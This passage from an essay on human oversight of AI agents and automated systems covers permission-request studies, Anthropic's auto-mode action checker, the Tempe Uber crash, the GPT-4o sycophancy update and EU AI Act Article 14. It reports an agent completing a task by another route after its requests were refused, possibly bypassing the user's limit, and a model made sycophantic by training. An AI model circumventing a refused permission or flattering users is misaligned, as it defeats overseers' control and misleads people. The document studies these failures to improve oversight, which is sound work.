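- They trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know.

One developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language new to him, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same task and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed, although agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

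Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The experiment with silent defects shows how relying on tests can fail. Data & Society describes a similar failure in a biology laboratory. An agent was supposed to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a video, then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

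Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and most gave agents small tasks in July and August 2025. Their habits may not carry over to agents that now work for hours. The interviews show that people use these shortcuts, but not how often they do so or how much harm results.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

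Most people said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and with unexpected requests (64%). Many said they would never grant access to sensitive data (62%) or full control of the machine (56%). If they act on this, their overall approval rate could be high even though they carefully refuse the few requests that matter. But these are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people who click without thinking may not remember doing so.

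Refusing an agent's request may not enforce the limit the user intended. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and finished the job another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit he had meant to set. An agent denied access to a password file, for example, could look for the password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

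Repeated approvals can be a poor guide to preferences. Some experimental permission systems learn from past decisions which requests to let through. If a moderator approved 50 suspensions at midnight without checking them properly because she wanted to go to bed, such a system would count these approvals as evidence that she wanted the accounts suspended, and would wrongly apply that preference to future requests.

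### Automating approvals or supporting the overseer

Anthropic responded by making auto mode, which no longer asks users to approve most actions, the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model checks the agent's proposed actions. This model receives the user's messages but not the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive justification might affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

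The best argument for having a model check actions instead of the user is that users often check them poorly. Many already let commands run unchecked, and the testers who saw a dangerous command usually approved it. A model can check every action without getting tired, and users who no longer answer dozens of prompts may have more attention for the plans they do question.

Auto mode's weak point is judging whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not expect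 the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. She knows what she meant, but auto mode makes the decision for her. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so they are a poor test of whether the check catches ordinary misunderstandings about what a user wanted. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though these customers also chose the mode themselves.

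Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer" and propose redesigning the work around the overseer. They suggest, among other things, that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in groups, take breaks, and regularly practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors. If a forum's operators slipped ten obviously wrong suspensions into a moderator's queue each month and she approved eight, they would learn that her reviews were failing without waiting for a real member to be wrongly suspended.

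Their strongest argument is that if developers treat careless approvals as signs of success and train the next model on them, that model may learn to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that tired people accept. Having another model oversee individual actions better would not restore people's ability to notice this. Breaks and planted errors can work even when people don't realise they are tired.

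The weak point is that Mitchell and colleagues don't test their many remedies together on people who supervise agents. Some of the remedies have worked poorly elsewhere. For example, people who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice gave up their correct answers after seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort. Tracking how people review is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to rate staff. Evidence that oversight itself erodes skill is also limited, and the colonoscopy study can't settle the question.

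The two positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They differ over whether people who have stopped doing routine reviews can still do the rare important one well. Anthropic's records compare how often harm occurred in each mode, but they don't measure how well auto mode users judge a dangerous change after months without approving anything.

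## Accident investigations and legal duties of oversight

When an overseer misses a dangerous failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct how it happened. They use logs, recordings and interviews to work out the chain of causes, then ask at each step whether a different action would have prevented the harm. Such a reconstruction can explain a single miss far better than usage records can.

An investigation can't show how often overseers miss such failures. If the moderator approves one disastrous suspension, a report on it will read much the same whether she had previously stopped five bad ones or five hundred, because nobody investigates the ones she stopped. One exception came in July 2026, when a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several such cases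 as narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator was on the loop, because the car would carry on unless she intervened.

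The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs and a camera facing the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
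| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
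| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never recognized that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

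Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert her when the delay began, even though the design relied on her most at that point. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would merely make the impact less severe.

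Uber banned phone use at the wheel, but records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on the driver's account throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its logs showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time.

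The operator could still respond to a clear alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time, so an alert at first detection might have been just early enough. But at that point the system classified the pedestrian as a vehicle in another lane, and an operator who heard an alarm for every such object would soon learn to ignore alarms.

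### Choices that made inattention likely

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the operator's phone use.

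Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's driving system was active, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group's track test of a standard model also showed that the car could avoid a similar collision or slow substantially before impact.

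Uber could have discovered that operators were using their phones, because every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

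The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible because she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Bainbridge had warned long before that people cannot keep watching when little happens. But the evidence for complacency is less direct than the evidence that she was using her phone. The programme started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during this trip. Recordings of her earlier trips could have shown whether her attention had declined over the months.

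Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of its software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. These changes show how many of the factors contributing to the crash the company could have altered. Because Uber made them together, nobody could tell from its later record how much each one helped.

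The report also shows how little one failure reveals about how often human monitors succeed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Some operators presumably braked for them, but without a count of those occasions, nobody can calculate how often operators braked when they needed to.

### Blaming the nearest person

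The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Although courts and the public assign blame, the board investigates only to prevent further accidents.

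In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it tends to get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's moral crumple zone is a human operator who had limited control over the system's behaviour but absorbs responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's main examples are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the systems had given them confusing information at the critical moment.

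The legal outcome in Tempe followed this pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis to hold Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's argument can hold even if the operator deserved much of the blame, because it concerns how responsibility is shared, and an operator can be at fault without being the only one at fault. Unlike a pilot facing contradictory instruments, she had working brakes and would have had a clear view of the road if she had looked. She also broke a rule she knew. But punishing her could not put a second operator back in the car or turn the Volvo's automatic braking back on.

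The moderator could end up in the same position without breaking any rule. If the forum's owner gives her 500 proposed suspensions an hour, she has about seven seconds for each. When she approves a wrongful suspension, the log will record her name and the time of her click, but probably not who set the pace.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Unlike the person in Tempe, who failed to notice a danger, some people noticed a problem with the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to other people's approval.

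OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

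Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The change in weights makes training push the model towards flattery, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same.

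Before the launch, OpenAI's usual tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

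A general call for more human feedback would not have helped, because the users and the testers were both already supplying it. The users judged single answers by whether they liked them, and a flattering answer does well on that measure. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The testers compared the model with a description of how it was supposed to behave, so they were better able to detect that training had gone wrong.

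OpenAI corrected the model quickly once it accepted that something was wrong. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI still had the earlier model. But according to OpenAI, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them.

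This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI doesn't report how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem, or how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about most releases, being right about this one would be weak evidence of good judgement. OpenAI has nevertheless committed to blocking launches because of such misgivings, even when the measurements look good. This should prevent some bad releases but may delay some good ones.

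### What Article 14 requires

OpenAI chose how much weight to give its testers. The European Union's AI Act legally requires some human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The moderator's filter would probably be in neither group.

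Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that will use it, or do both. Under Article 26, that organisation, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

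The text published by the European Commission lists what the system must enable these overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop

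The first three abilities help the overseer detect problems, and the last two help correct them. Article 14 requires the provider to make all five possible. It does not make the overseer personally liable for failing to use them, nor does it set a minimum share of problems the overseer must catch.

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into product law. It requires that people be able to remain aware of the bias, which is easier to arrange than getting them to resist it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but wrong suggestions have misled even experienced radiologists in experiments. The provider could do more by showing overseers where the system tends to fail, or by letting the deployer insert known errors to test whether overseers catch them.

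The operator of the Tempe car had most of the abilities that Article 14 lists, although the article would not apply to the car directly because European law leaves cars to separate rules. She had three weeks of training, including on the system's limits, and could take control by braking, steering or pressing a knob. But she was not paying attention, and the company had removed several things that might have kept her attentive or made up for her inattention. A regulator could still find that such a car failed the general requirement of effective oversight, but would have to examine the operator's working conditions as well as the controls.

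Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, unless an exception applies in areas such as law enforcement or border control. Two people can still make the same mistake, especially if both trust the system, but the rule at least requires a second person to check, a safeguard Uber had removed.

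None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
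| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including copies sold later. For example, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies without meeting the oversight requirements, as long as it never changes the tool's design significantly.

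The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. From February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained who the required overseer is or how companies should comply. Part of this complaint may be temporary, because the Commission has to issue guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission will find it harder to ensure through guidelines that the appointed person does the judging. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors OpenAI used to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

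### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, questioned this approach before the AI Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stressed that officials had discretion to overrule it, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that research gives little support for this assumption.

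Green's second argument is that policies requiring human oversight do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy an unreliable score for detecting fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that an official will review every case. This promise may win approval for the score without making it more accurate. If the official then follows a wrong score, the agency can blame the official, and the vendor can say its product only gave advice. Elish describes how the nearest person gets blamed after a failure, and Green adds that a formal duty of oversight can determine in advance who that will be.

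Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can perform any oversight role it gives them. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This reverses the burden of proof, so the welfare agency could no longer answer its critics by promising that officials will review the scores. It would have to show that they catch enough wrong scores to make the system acceptable.

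His first argument is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. Hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty risk scores, and social workers in Colorado often seem to have had good reasons for not acting on high ones. In pretrial decisions, most of the judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have done. These mixed results are evidence against rejecting human oversight in general, but they strengthen the case for testing each arrangement before relying on it.

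Later writers have accepted that overseers are fallible but still defend a role for them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) argues that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. He would apply the same principles to people who oversee AI, for instance by having them justify their decisions, limiting their terms and making some decisions collectively. Like Green, Laux wants institutions to check the overseer, but he focuses more on making the overseer's work trustworthy, whereas Green would first ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

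In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their side and explain the decision, even if this rarely changes the result. A person can also slow a process down or keep it going when the machine breaks. Crootof and her colleagues argue that lawmakers should state which of these roles they intend and provide the conditions it requires. On this view, an overseer who catches few errors may still be useful, for example as a sympathetic listener, but should not be presented as a safeguard against wrong scores.

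Green's proposal has practical difficulties. A small agency may lack the staff to run a proper test, and a short test can easily miss rare failures. Public approval doesn't guarantee quality, since voters may support a harsh and inaccurate fraud score if they expect it to affect only other people. The institutions would also need to keep gathering evidence after adopting a system, because overseers who perform well in a trial may stop checking once the system has been right for a year.
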